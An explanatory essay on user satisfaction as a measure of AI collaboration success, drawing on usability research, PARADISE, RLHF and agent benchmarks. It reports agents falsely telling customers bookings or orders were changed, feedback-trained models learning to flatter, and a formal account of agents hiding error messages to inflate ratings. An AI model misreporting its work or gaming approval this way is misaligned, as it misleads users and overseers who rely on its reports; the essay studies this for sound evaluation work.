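# User satisfaction as a measure of whether an AI collaboration has succeeded

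## What satisfaction and success mean in work with an AI

User satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of how something went. People who build or study AI assistants often ask for it with a star rating, a thumbs-up button or a short survey at the end of a chat, because it is easy to collect and suits almost any task. Many then treat a high score as evidence that the assistant did its job. Whether they are right to do so depends a good deal on what the user could see and how the score will be used.

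In an invented example, a customer asks an airline's AI agent (a chat program that can also operate the booking system) to move her flight from Tuesday to Thursday. The agent apologises for the trouble, finds a seat, quotes the fee and tells her everything is arranged. She rates the chat 6 out of 7, but the agent never changed the booking, so she is still booked on Tuesday's flight.

The session is a small collaboration in which a traveller and an AI system work towards something she wants. Her satisfaction is her rating of 6. The outcome is whatever the collaboration changed in the world or in her, whether or not she has noticed. Here, the booking is unchanged and she wrongly believes she flies on Thursday. Success means an outcome that is good by the standard somebody has chosen for the task. If the standard is a Thursday flight in the booking system, the session failed.

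Satisfaction can be inferred from users' behaviour without asking them directly. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) describes a model that uses behavioural signals to predict how satisfied people are with AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. An inferred score like this still measures satisfaction, because it estimates the user's judgement.

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) recorded sessions similar to the invented one. In *GAUGE*, they had language models play customers and bring test tasks to 25 AI agents. One simulated customer asked an airline agent for the cheapest business-class round trip on unchanged dates and ended the chat with warm thanks. Another model, playing an ordinary shopper who rates how a chat felt, gave it 7 out of 7, though the new booking was not the one the task required. In a shop task, the agent said it had changed all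 the customer's pending T-shirt orders when one had not changed, and three human readers gave that conversation 5.5 out of 7. The tests show that a failed conversation can read like a good one, but because the customers were simulated, we can't tell from them how often real customers make the same mistake.

### Success by which standard?

Those verdicts come from a simple test. *τ-bench* (2024), the forerunner of the task set that Bodhwani and colleagues used, stores each simulated customer's orders and bookings in a database. When the conversation ends, a program determines success from the final state of the database and what the agent told the customer. The simulated customer never sees the exchanges between the agent and the database, just as a real customer never sees an airline's internal system. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts this automated check as a strength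 because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. An outcome that can be checked this way is called a verifiable outcome.

Someone still had to decide what the database should contain. A claim that an AI collaboration succeeded means little unless it specifies the standard for success. Suppose the agent had moved the flight to Thursday, as the customer asked. Judged by her instruction, the session would have succeeded. But if she wanted to reach a wedding that afternoon, which she didn't mention, and the new flight landed at nine in the evening, the session would have failed by her deeper aim. If the flight landed in time but the ticket was nonrefundable, and she badly needed a refund a month later, the booking would have met her instruction and her aim but not her later interests.

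Even careful testers can misjudge success by applying a standard the user never set. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer on behalf of simulated users. In some tasks, the user asked only for a draft or asked to review the work before anything was sent. The agent correctly prepared the draft, stopped, and reported that it had sent nothing. At that point, 62% of the simulated users judged the task done. After a check of the website found no change, average satisfaction in these cases was 1.86 on a five-point scale. Satisfaction was low because the check required a change to the site, so agents that had followed instructions were counted as failing.

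The right standard depends on the work. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) suggests automatic tests for computer code and expert ratings for medical advice. It says users' own ratings may be appropriate for service tasks, where the point is whether the user got what they wanted. That seems fair for a restaurant suggestion, which the user can judge by eating there. The case for user ratings is much weaker in the airline example, because the customer gave her rating before she could find out whether she had got what she wanted.

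### Three uses of a satisfaction score

In most of these settings, satisfaction is a proxy. People measure it in place of what they care about because it is easier to get. How good a proxy has to be depends on the job.

Satisfaction ratings need the least accuracy when they are used to monitor a system already in service. An airline that tracks its average rating from week to week mainly needs the number to move when the service changes. A constant error does little harm, because even if politeness adds a point to every rating, a sudden drop is still a reason to investigate. The airline would miss any fault that customers can't see, however, and it could mistake a change in the customers for a change in the agent. Bodhwani and colleagues found that agents succeeded equally often with anxious simulated customers and with sceptical, haggling ones, yet the model-generated satisfaction ratings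 for the two groups differed by 1.2 points out of 7. The average could therefore change in a week with more hagglers, even if the agent stayed the same.

Comparing two systems by user satisfaction also requires the error in the ratings to be the same for both. If one agent is more charming, its charm raises its rating, and the closer the two are in ability, the less charm it takes to reverse their order. Among the 25 agents in *GAUGE*, a judging model that could read the agents' actions as well as their words ranked the worse agent higher in fewer than 1% of pairs whose success rates were far apart. In pairs within ten percentage points of each other, it did so 31% of the time, where random guessing would do so 50% of the time. A model that rated only how the chat felt did about as badly on those close pairs. Close pairs matter most because a company usually compares its current agent with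 a slightly altered one.

Training a model to raise the satisfaction score is the most demanding use of that score. Training searches for any kind of reply that raises it, including kinds nobody considered when checking that the score was a sound measure. A proxy can therefore be adequate for the other two uses and still fail at this one.

### Satisfaction as one part of usability

Researchers who study how people use computers separated satisfaction from success long before chat assistants existed. The usual reference is ISO 9241-11, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. Its current edition, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), defines usability as the extent to which particular users can reach particular goals in a particular setting with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely they reach those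 goals. Efficiency is the resources they use, such as time, effort or money, relative to the results.

The standard defines satisfaction as how far the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet the user's "needs and expectations". Because expectations count, a customer who expected forty minutes on hold may be satisfied with a quick, courteous call that doesn't solve her problem. The standard also defines harm from use as bad consequences for health, safety, finances or the environment, including harm to people other than the user. It lists avoiding such harm as a separate outcome, outside usability.

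The components are worth keeping apart because they do not always rise and fall together. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, obtained the raw data of 73 studies and found an average correlation of 0.164 between effectiveness and satisfaction. Correlation ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means two measures move together perfectly, 0 means they have no straight-line relationship, and a negative value means one tends to fall as the other rises. By the convention the paper cites, 0.1 is a small effect, 0.3 a medium one and 0.5 a large one. Squaring 0.164 shows that each measure accounts for under 3% of the variation in the other.

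An earlier review by Nielsen and Levy was more encouraging. Hornbæk and Law report that it found users preferred the system with which they performed best in about three-quarters of 57 studies. Both results can be true because Nielsen and Levy asked whether preference and performance favoured the same system overall, while Hornbæk and Law correlated individual participants' scores, task by task where the data allowed. A group's preference can identify the better of two systems even when one person's rating is almost no guide to how that person's own task went.

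The most helpful way to interpret a single rating is to compare the failure rate among sessions with that rating to the base rate, which is the failure rate among all sessions. Suppose 40 of every 100 sessions with the airline's agent fail. If 40 of every 100 highly rated sessions also fail, a high rating carries no information about whether a session failed, and the airline would learn as much by picking sessions at random. Bodhwani and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern in one sample, with 57.5% against a base rate of 57.3%.

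### PARADISE and the price of a misunderstanding

With separate components, a designer has to decide how much of one is worth giving up for another. Designers of spoken dialogue systems, which people talked to over the telephone, faced this problem in the 1990s. One train-timetable system checked every detail with the caller and got more requests right than a rival that checked less, but its conversations took about twice as long. Nobody had a principled way to say which system was better.

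Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed that users' satisfaction should set the exchange rate. Their formula is

$$\text{Performance} = \alpha \cdot \mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \cdot \mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

The symbol κ (kappa) stands for task success. It compares the details that the system and the caller actually settled on, such as the departure city, with the details the task called for, and it corrects for lucky guesses:

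$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

P(A) is the share of details that match, and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. With 79.5% matching and 7.9% expected by chance, κ is 0.777, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Each cᵢ is a cost of the conversation, such as the total number of utterances or the number spent repairing a misunderstanding. The function 𝒩 puts everything on a common scale by counting how many standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) a value lies from the average. A conversation of 23 utterances, where the average is 38.6 and the standard deviation 18.9, scores −0.83. The weights α and wᵢ set how much success and each cost count. To find them, the researcher collects satisfaction ratings and runs a linear regression, which finds the weights that make the formula best reproduce those ratings.

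In a worked example in the paper, which uses made-up data, success gets a weight of 0.40 and repairs get 0.78. Agent A is more successful on average (a κ of 0.83 against 0.66) but needs far more repairs, so its overall score is −0.44 and Agent B's is +0.44. The gap isn't statistically significant, but it shows how the method is meant to work. If users mind repairs more than wrong answers, the agent with more wrong answers can score higher. The formula's "performance" score is, in effect, predicted satisfaction. Walker and colleagues also concede that κ doesn't reward better solutions, so an agent that suggests an express train over a local one earns nothing extra. In the terms used above, κ measures whether the agent carried out the instruction, not whether it served the deeper aim.

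Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, used the formula to train ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the phone. ELVIS learned from 219 conversations with 73 users through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that earn more of it. Walker argued against using satisfaction alone as the reward, because a system that doesn't help the user complete a task can't be called successful. But her success term was the user's answer to whether they had completed the task, so it would have counted the airline session as a success. Users had also filled in a form with the information they found, which would have allowed an objective check, but Walker used their belief because earlier results suggested that it predicted satisfaction better.

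*Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes tests on three working systems in which the PARADISE framework could predict users' ratings but could not distinguish between groups of users. By the time of *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review of the field, PARADISE served mostly as a baseline for newer methods. Imai and colleagues have since revived the idea of weighing quality against cost, but they score the finished work independently and keep users' ratings out of the formula so that they can check the ratings against its result.

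### Approval as a target

Today's chat assistants get much of their manner from reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its basic form, people compare two or more responses to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a preference model, a second model that predicts which response people will like. The assistant then produces responses, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant towards higher scores. PARADISE used satisfaction to weigh success against cost, whereas this training uses approval as the reward, so completing a task counts only to the extent that it makes someone prefer the response.

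Approval used as a training signal can come from ordinary users as well as paid raters. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses the heart emoji that people attach to a chatbot's replies, because hearts are plentiful enough to use at scale, clear in meaning, and correlated with longer-term signs of satisfaction, such as users coming back. These are sensible properties for a training signal, but none of them concerns whether the user's task got done.

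The usual worry about making user satisfaction a target is Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to lose its link to the goal once people make it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Customers may rate polite agents highly because the polite agents currently happen to be the competent ones. An agent trained to raise the rating can learn to be polite without becoming competent.

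*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on developing chat models in live use, describes training models to predict when a user would give a thumbs-up. In a small study, those predictions largely agreed with the preference model about which of two chat models was better, so they seemed usable for choosing between systems. The developers judged them unsuitable as a direct training target because users tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, while saying thanks or good night, and often skipped it when the assistant asked a clarifying question early on. A model trained on that signal would learn to flatter and to stop asking clarifying questions. Instead, the developers used the predictions as one extra score for ranking candidate replies.

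## Why overall satisfaction may capture what other measures miss

Customers may give high ratings for politeness, but replacing the ratings with a database check could lose information, because the check covers only what somebody thought to write into it. The airline customer may also want to understand the fare rules, stop worrying about the trip and sit somewhere that suits a bad knee she never mentioned. These are unmeasured goods, things of value in a collaboration that no separate measure records. If her rating reflects some of them, it may be worth collecting even though it was wrong about the booking.

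There are three separate arguments that overall satisfaction captures what other measures miss. They come from research on life satisfaction, the economics of pay, and a mathematical result about optimising an incomplete goal.

### One rating, the user's own weights

*Kolab* (2026), a benchmark of people working with AI agents on long tasks, illustrates how much a single rating has to cover. In one experiment, a model watches a video of a person working with an agent and rates the collaboration with a whole number from 1 to 5. It is told to consider whether the agent understood the task, took corrections well, saved effort, suggested useful ideas, produced accurate work, kept things running smoothly and let the person overrule it. It gets no guidance on how much each of these counts.

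Somebody has to choose those weights. *RealCLI* (2026), a benchmark for command-line agents, multiplies an agent's task success by a score for collaboration. An agent with 0.9 for success and 0.5 for collaboration gets 0.45, and so does an agent with the two scores reversed. A developer trying to end an outage would be unlikely to rate those two agents equally.

Users also differ in the weights they assign. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) reports a survey in which developers seemed to hold fundamentally different views of what collaborating with an agent means. Their goals fell into nine kinds. One respondent worked closely with the agent when the code was unfamiliar, then aimed for a plan they could hand over with confidence, so even one person's weights can change during a project.

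An overall rating lets each user apply their own weights. Economists who study happiness make the same argument about whole lives. In *The Origins of Happiness*, Clark, Flèche, Layard and colleagues (2018) measure well-being by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives overall. They prefer this question partly because people answer it according to what they consider important, so researchers don't have to decide how much health is worth in income. Researchers can estimate the weights afterwards with a regression, much as PARADISE did for phone calls.

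The argument fails if people answer a different question from the one on the form. Schwarz and Clore (1983), in *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being*, telephoned people on sunny and rainy days and found that they reported more satisfaction with their lives on sunny days. The difference disappeared when the interviewer first asked about the weather, which suggests that people had been treating a passing mood as information about their lives. Similarly, a user who has had a bad morning might rate a chat lower because of their mood.

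Later evidence makes this less worrying. Lucas and Lawless (2013), in *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?*, examined ratings from over a million Americans and found that the day's weather had no reliable effect. The effects of moods unrelated to the assistant also tend to average out, so they can distort a single rating but matter little to a company comparing two agents over 10,000 sessions.

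Adapted expectations are harder to deal with because they can push a whole group's ratings in the same direction. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who live with deprivation learn to expect little and report more contentment than their circumstances warrant. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cites a health survey from Bengal in 1944, the year after the famine. Nearly half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, against about 2.5% of the widows. Sen attributed the gap to what the two groups had learned to expect. The customer who expects forty minutes on hold and is pleased with any quick call is a milder case.

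If a company randomly assigns customers to one of two agents, both groups arrive with the same expectations, so the difference between their ratings is still informative. Random assignment doesn't help a company that wants to know whether its only agent is any good, or one that tracks ratings over several years. If the agent improves as fast as customers' expectations rise, the average rating may not change.

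The philosopher Daniel Haybron (2008), in *The Pursuit of Unhappiness*, doubts that life satisfaction measures well-being even when people answer calmly and carefully. Whether people are satisfied with their lives depends on the standard they set and on which attitude seems fitting to them. Someone may call herself satisfied out of gratitude, or because she dislikes complaining, while believing that her life is going badly. I think this is less of a problem for a chat about a flight, because the user has a definite purpose to judge it against. Still, a top rating may only mean that the session was good enough for her.

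Even an honest and accurate satisfaction rating may leave out things people want. Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, gave people pairs of options, such as a job that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep and one that paid $140,000 but had odd hours and allowed about six. People said which option they would choose and which they expected to give them greater well-being. The answers usually matched, and a sense of purpose, control over one's life, social status and the family's happiness helped explain the systematic exceptions. A student might likewise choose a demanding tutor over a pleasant one, knowing she'll enjoy the lessons less.

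People can weigh things differently when they rate their satisfaction than when they make a choice. In a later study, *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), the same team surveyed 561 medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train. The trade-offs implied by the students' expected life satisfaction differed from those implied by their rankings, but were closer to them than the trade-offs implied by their expected happiness. This is a reason to ask users how a session went overall rather than how much they enjoyed it.

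### How much error a rating can contain

These objections all concern error in satisfaction ratings, so it helps to work out how much error the ratings can contain before a narrower but more accurate measure does better.

Suppose a session can provide five goods: a correct booking, a fair price, a clear explanation, saved time and less worry. They matter equally and vary independently from session to session, each with a variance of 1 (variance is the square of the standard deviation). The total value of a session, V, is their sum and has a variance of 5. A checklist, C, measures the booking and the price perfectly and misses the rest. Its correlation with total value is

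$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(C,V)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(C)\operatorname{Var}(V)}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{2 \times 5}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{5}} \approx 0.63$$

Satisfaction, S, reflects all five goods but adds random error with variance σ². Its correlation with total value is

$$\sqrt{\frac{5}{5+\sigma^2}}$$

That comes to 0.71 with an error variance of 5, which makes satisfaction the better measure, and 0.58 with an error variance of 10, at which point the checklist is better. The two are equal at an error variance of 7.5, so a rating can contain one and a half times as much random error as real information and still match a checklist that measures two goods perfectly.

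The allowance shrinks quickly as the checklist gets longer:

| Goods on the checklist, out of five | Checklist's correlation with total value | Error variance at which satisfaction only ties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.25 |

The assumption that the goods are independent also favours satisfaction. In practice, an agent that gets bookings right may tend to explain them well too, so a checklist of bookings would also give some evidence about explanations. If every pair of goods correlates at 0.5, the two-item checklist correlates with total value at 0.89. Total value then has a variance of 15, and satisfaction tracks it less closely than the checklist does once satisfaction's error variance exceeds 3.75.

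The case for satisfaction depends on whether the user's error is random as well as on how large it is. Averaging 100 ratings, each with an independent error variance of 10, cuts the error variance to 0.1. But averaging doesn't reduce a bias such as the effect of charm. If charm adds a full point to every rating of agent B, and B provides half a point less real value than agent A, B will rate half a point higher however many ratings the company collects. Applying the checklist to more sessions doesn't help either, because it will still miss an improvement in clarity.

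Satisfaction can be useful even when it correlates less strongly with total value than the checklist does. With an error variance of 10, the correlation is 0.58 for satisfaction and 0.63 for the checklist, but 0.73 for the best weighted combination of the two. The combination does better because the rating still carries some information about the three goods that the checklist misses.

### Rewarding what nobody could specify

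Economists who study pay have a similar reason to value a person's overall judgement. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, consider an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Spending time on one task often leaves less for the others, so a large bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity or clear writing, so a fixed salary can work better than a bonus.

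*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) models an employer and an employee who can both see what the employee contributed, though neither could prove it in court. A contract can therefore reward only a measurable stand-in, but the employer can also promise a bonus based on their own judgement of the real contribution. Employees will believe the promise as long as the employer would lose more from the broken trust than they would save by not paying the bonus.

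In work with an AI, the task specification and its automatic check serve as the contract, and the user's rating resembles the employer's judgement. *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why the specification is usually incomplete. People change their goals as they learn more, and their first request often names a surface goal instead of the deeper one.

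They illustrate this with five cases, most of them sketches of typical use. In one, a client gets a financial plan and then, after talking to colleagues, realises that they had misjudged their own tolerance for risk. The client couldn't have put the right tolerance in the request, because they didn't yet know it. When the client asks for something more cautious, the agent contradicts itself and invents reasons for risky investments. In another, a tourist gets a week's itinerary for Rome, can't find out why the agent chose those sights and eventually gives up on the plan. In a third, a mathematics professor gets one useful idea from many flawed proofs and later thinks working alone would have been faster. All three would probably give low ratings, even though the agent had technically done what they asked.

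A rating might well miss the other two problems. A data scientist who overlooks wrong assumptions because the report is too long could still leave the session pleased, as could a student who finishes a maths assignment without understanding it. The pay model assumes that the person making the judgement can see the real contribution. Users often can't, and this is the most serious weakness in the analogy. Judgements can also be influenced. An employee whose bonus depends on the manager's opinion has a reason to flatter the manager, much as a model trained on thumbs-up ratings would learn to flatter users.

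These problems are a reason to combine ratings with other measures. Baker and colleagues show that an employer can often do best by using a contract and personal judgement together, with each making up for some of the other's faults. The combined score in the five-goods example works similarly. A database check can settle whether the flight moved, and the rating can help with questions like whether the customer understood the new fare.

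An employer who has to pay a bonus for good work is always somewhat tempted to deny that the work was good. Users mostly don't have this problem, since a user loses nothing by giving five stars. But she also loses nothing by giving them carelessly, so rating the work gives her no reason to check the booking first.

### What happens to the goods left out

Goodhart's law applies to a checklist as much as to a rating, and optimizing for a checklist may worsen the things it leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a system whose objective includes only some of the things a person cares about.

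Their example is a platform that recommends content. The designer cares about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. The true value is their sum, but the four compete for limited attention and space on the screen:

$$s_A^2 + s_B^2 + s_C^2 + s_D^2 \leq 100$$

Suppose diversity and well-being start at 7 each, while revenue and engagement start at 1 each. That uses the whole budget and gives a total value of 16. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement, so it shifts resources towards them. Total value rises at first, and if the system raises the two together, total value peaks at 20 when all four attributes equal 5. The system continues past that point because its own score is still rising. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. Its score has risen from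 2 to 14.1, while total value has fallen from 16 to 14.1. In the paper's runs of the example, total value also ended below its starting point whichever two attributes the objective contained.

Their general theorem says that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed objective that omits at least one attribute will eventually push true value below any level you care to name. The conditions are fairly demanding:

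- More of any attribute always increases value and always uses up more of the limited resource, with no sudden jumps in either.
- The system keeps going until its score is as high as it can get, or grows without limit.
- For any chosen level of value, the states that are feasible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to something impossible or bad.
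- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do that much damage.

The last condition limits how alarmed one should be. In the example above, the loss stops at 14.1 because pushing diversity or well-being below zero would free no resources. An airline's agent that neglects friendliness may at worst be curt with a customer, but one that neglects privacy or the customer's money could do much more damage.

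The theorem requires only that a measure omit one good, and a satisfaction score meets that condition because it omits whatever the user can't see. Satisfaction leaves out fewer goods than a short checklist does, but that isn't enough reason to prefer it, since covering four goods out of five offers no general protection.

One of the paper's remedies offers a better defence. The person keeps revising the objective, each time choosing the attributes where a little more of the limited resource would add the most value. This guarantees improvement as long as the system doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly between revisions, and the attributes still differ in how much extra value they would bring. Fresh ratings can do something similar. If an agent starts cutting its explanations short and customers mark it down, the company learns that explanations now deserve more attention.

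However, the person in the model sees the full state of the world before each revision, while the airline customer sees only a chat. The argument also depends heavily on the system not being wasteful. If the system could destroy a great deal of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, the only safe course would be to switch it off at once. So the argument supports asking users repeatedly, but it doesn't make satisfaction safe as a fixed objective.

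### Where completion scores and users disagree

*UserBench* (2025) tested models with simulated users who start with vague goals and reveal their preferences gradually. On average, the models' answers fitted all of a user's intentions only 20% of the time, and even the best models uncovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by asking. A checklist written from the opening request would therefore miss much of what these users were set up to want.

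*PersonaCUABench* gives nine models the same 74 tasks, first in their original wording and then in the words of simulated people who differ in age, income, expertise and time pressure. The average share of requirements met fell from 0.689 to 0.441 when the simulated people asked. Hidden needs explain only part of that drop. In 59.9% of the runs that lost points, the agent attempted what the user had asked for but got something wrong that a good checklist would catch.

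The runs in which the agent met every requirement are better evidence for satisfaction. In these runs, the simulated people gave the top rating only 62.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for requests in the original wording. They gave 3 or less out of 5 in 25.9% of cases, compared with 9.5%. The lower ratings evidently reflect something the requirements didn't cover. But one language model played all these people, and it rated the original requests without a personal profile. Part of the gap may exist simply because the profiles gave it more preferences that the agent could fail to meet. The paper cautions that simulated ratings can't replace feedback from real users.

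In *PIPA* (Kim, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 16 people each read six pairs of conversations between an agent and a simulated customer and chose the more satisfactory conversation in each pair. On airline tasks, both agents had a completion score of 0.26, but one had a higher average across five measures (0.64 against 0.56), including how well its information fitted the request and whether it followed the company's rules. The participants tended to prefer that agent, so they were responding to something besides completion.

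The participants cared about completion too. On retail tasks, two agents had the same average of 0.64, but one had a completion score of 0.36 and the other 0.15. Participants tended to prefer the one that completed more. Since completion is one of the five measures in the average, the preferred agent must have scored slightly lower on the other four combined. The participants were also reading about somebody else's problem, so they had no personal stake in whether it was solved.

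Other measures can also miss how much effort the user put in. Shen and colleagues propose plotting the usefulness of the joint work against the user's effort. In their simulated travel-planning tests, extra effort from the user often brought little or no improvement over an agent working alone. A plan that took five minutes and an equally good one that took an hour of corrections would get the same score if only the final itinerary were judged. The user who spent the hour might consider the collaboration less successful, and can show that in an overall rating.

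The largest test with real users is *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026), which studied about 15,000 people using OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, across more than 36,000 sessions. After each stretch of work, users could rate the agent from one to five stars. The researchers randomly assigned conversations to versions of the agent built on different language models.

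GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, yet satisfaction with it was 7.83% lower. The researchers matched each session to the benchmark it most resembled and found that users preferred Claude on four of the seven kinds of task. The disagreement was greatest for writing code from scratch, where GPT-5 was 19% ahead on the benchmark and 17.9% behind in users' ratings.

Chen and colleagues also correlated the differences in ratings with the differences in benchmark scores. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet against Claude Sonnet 4, they report 0.66. For Claude Sonnet 4 against GPT-5, their table gives −0.18 and their text −0.11, and they describe the ratings and benchmarks as anti-correlated. I would put little weight on that, because the seven pairs of differences in the table give about +0.30, and with only seven kinds of task, even 0.66 isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. The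 disagreement between ratings and benchmarks over which model is better, especially for code written from scratch, is more useful evidence.

The users' behaviour gives some reason to trust their judgment, though they could still be wrong. Among the rated sessions, those with GPT-5 had 32% fewer user messages and 16% fewer code pushes than those with Claude (a push sends changes to a project's shared copy). People seem to have given up sooner with GPT-5 and kept less of the work, which is hard to explain by Claude's charm alone.

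But the ratings were only weakly related to pushes, with a correlation of 0.117 across sessions, and users rated only about 5% of their interactions. A push is also only a rough sign of success, since people sometimes push code that turns out to be broken. The ratings give someone choosing between the two models information that the benchmarks missed, but running the tests is a much better way to find out whether a particular piece of code works.

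## How to judge in advance whether satisfaction will track outcomes

A team launching an assistant usually has ratings long before it has any outcomes to compare them with. Once it has both, it can test the link statistically, but until then it has to judge from the nature of the work. Six conditions make it more likely that satisfaction will follow outcomes, and each comes with a question to ask about one's own case:

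1. The user can see the result. If the task failed, what would look different to the user?
2. The result arrives before the rating. How long would a failure take to show, and when does the survey go out?
3. The user is competent to judge the result. Could this person tell a good answer from a plausible bad one?
4. The costs fall on the user. Who else pays if the user gets what they want?
5. The system can't raise the rating without improving the outcome. What is the cheapest way to gain a point?
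6. The user's expectations are stable. Have the users changed since the last measurement, or has the company started promising them something different?

Counting how many conditions a task meets is of little use, because badly failing one can be enough to stop satisfaction from tracking outcomes. The airline customer could judge a flight booking and would have suffered the consequences of a wrong one, but she couldn't see the booking.

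### What the user can see

Satisfaction is more likely to track outcomes when users can check the result before rating it. A user who asks an assistant to cut a wedding speech to two minutes can read the result aloud and time it. But if she asks an agent to back up her photographs, she sees only a message that the backup is complete, and may not learn whether it works until her laptop fails. Any rating she gives before then can only reflect how the backup appeared to go.

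Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when developers train a system on feedback of this kind. In their model, a person sees some signs of what the system did, forms a belief about what really happened, and judges the work by the value they expect it to have:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

Here o is what the person saw, s is a course of events that could have led to it, and G(s) is how good those events really are for the person. B(s | o) is the probability the person assigns to those events after seeing o.

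In the paper's main example, an agent tries to install two programs while the user sees only a log. If the second installation fails, the agent can leave the error message in the log or add a command that suppresses it. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the user can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure.

Suppose, using invented values, that a skipped installation is worth 0 to the user, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because it is harder to repair. If the user thinks there is a probability p that a silent log conceals a failure, the user will value a silent log at −5p. Hiding the error therefore earns better feedback than showing it whenever p is below 0.8, even though it leaves the user worse off. In the paper's simulations of this example, the system switched between hiding errors and reporting them exactly where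 the theory predicted.

Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for cases where a trained system makes people overestimate its work more than the best possible system would, and earns better feedback. A suspicious user creates the opposite problem, which they call overjustification. If the user doubts that a quiet installation happened, the agent learns to print long logs that the user would rather not read. They compare the agent to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next week.

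Their central theorem says that training on such feedback produces at least one of these faults whenever it favours a system that looks best over one that is best. The reasoning is short. Let J be a system's average true value and J_obs its average apparent value. The difference between them is the average overestimate, E⁺, minus the average underestimate, E⁻:

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

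A system that looks best but isn't has higher apparent performance (J_obs) than the truly best system and lower true performance (J). Its overestimation minus its underestimation (E⁺ − E⁻) must therefore be larger, which means more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. It shows deceptive inflation if it is overestimated more and gets better feedback, and overjustification if it is underestimated less and produces a worse result.

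The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the user, and that the user's beliefs don't adjust to the particular system. If users reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how an agent behaved, their feedback would be right on average even if they saw nothing, but no user meets those conditions. The model also leaves out anything the system says about its own work. The airline agent told the customer that everything was arranged, so a chat agent probably has more ways to mislead than the model includes.

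Developers can do somewhat better by modelling what users saw. In four small tests, ordinary training never produced the best behaviour, while training with a correct model of the user's beliefs produced it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. But no number of ratings can supply some of the missing information. For example, a successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so developers can't learn from feedback which of the two the user would prefer.

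### What unnoticed failures do to a score

Suppose 1,000 people each use an agent once, and 700 of the sessions succeed while 300 fail. Users are satisfied with 90% of the successes and 90% of the failures they don't notice, since those look like successes to them. They are satisfied with only 10% of the failures they notice.

If users notice 90% of failures, 630 successes and 54 failures end in satisfaction. The satisfied-but-failed rate, the share of satisfied sessions that failed, is 54 out of 684, or 7.9%. If they notice only 20%, 222 failures end in satisfaction and the rate is 222 out of 852, or 26.1%.

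| Failures that users notice | Users satisfied | Satisfied sessions that failed | Dissatisfied sessions that failed | Correlation of satisfaction with success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 68.4% | 7.9% | 77.8% | 0.71 |
| 50% | 78.0% | 19.2% | 68.2% | 0.44 |
| 20% | 85.2% | 26.1% | 52.7% | 0.21 |
| 0% | 90.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0 |

When users notice one failure in five, a session that satisfied the user is only slightly less likely to have failed than a session picked at random, while one that dissatisfied the user is much more likely to have failed. A company can then sensibly use low ratings to find problems, but it will learn very little from high ones.

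The average rating also rises when users notice fewer failures, even if the agent does no better. A worse agent can therefore be rated above a better one. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time, and whose users notice 90% of its failures, satisfies 68.4% of users, while one that succeeds 60% of the time, and whose users notice 20% of its failures, satisfies 83.6%.

The airline could largely meet the visibility condition by showing customers the actual booking before asking for a rating. If that raised the share of failures customers notice from 20% to 90%, satisfaction would fall by almost 17 points even though the agent had not changed. The team should expect this drop and keep showing the booking despite it.

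### Delay, skill and other people's costs

A result can be easy to see but arrive after the user has rated the help. A cook who asks how to rescue a split sauce knows within a minute whether the advice worked. Someone who asks for help with a tax return may hear nothing from the tax office for a year, so a survey at the end of the chat will mostly measure relief at having finished. Ratings of advice about a quarrel or a job can also fall after people act on the advice and regret it.

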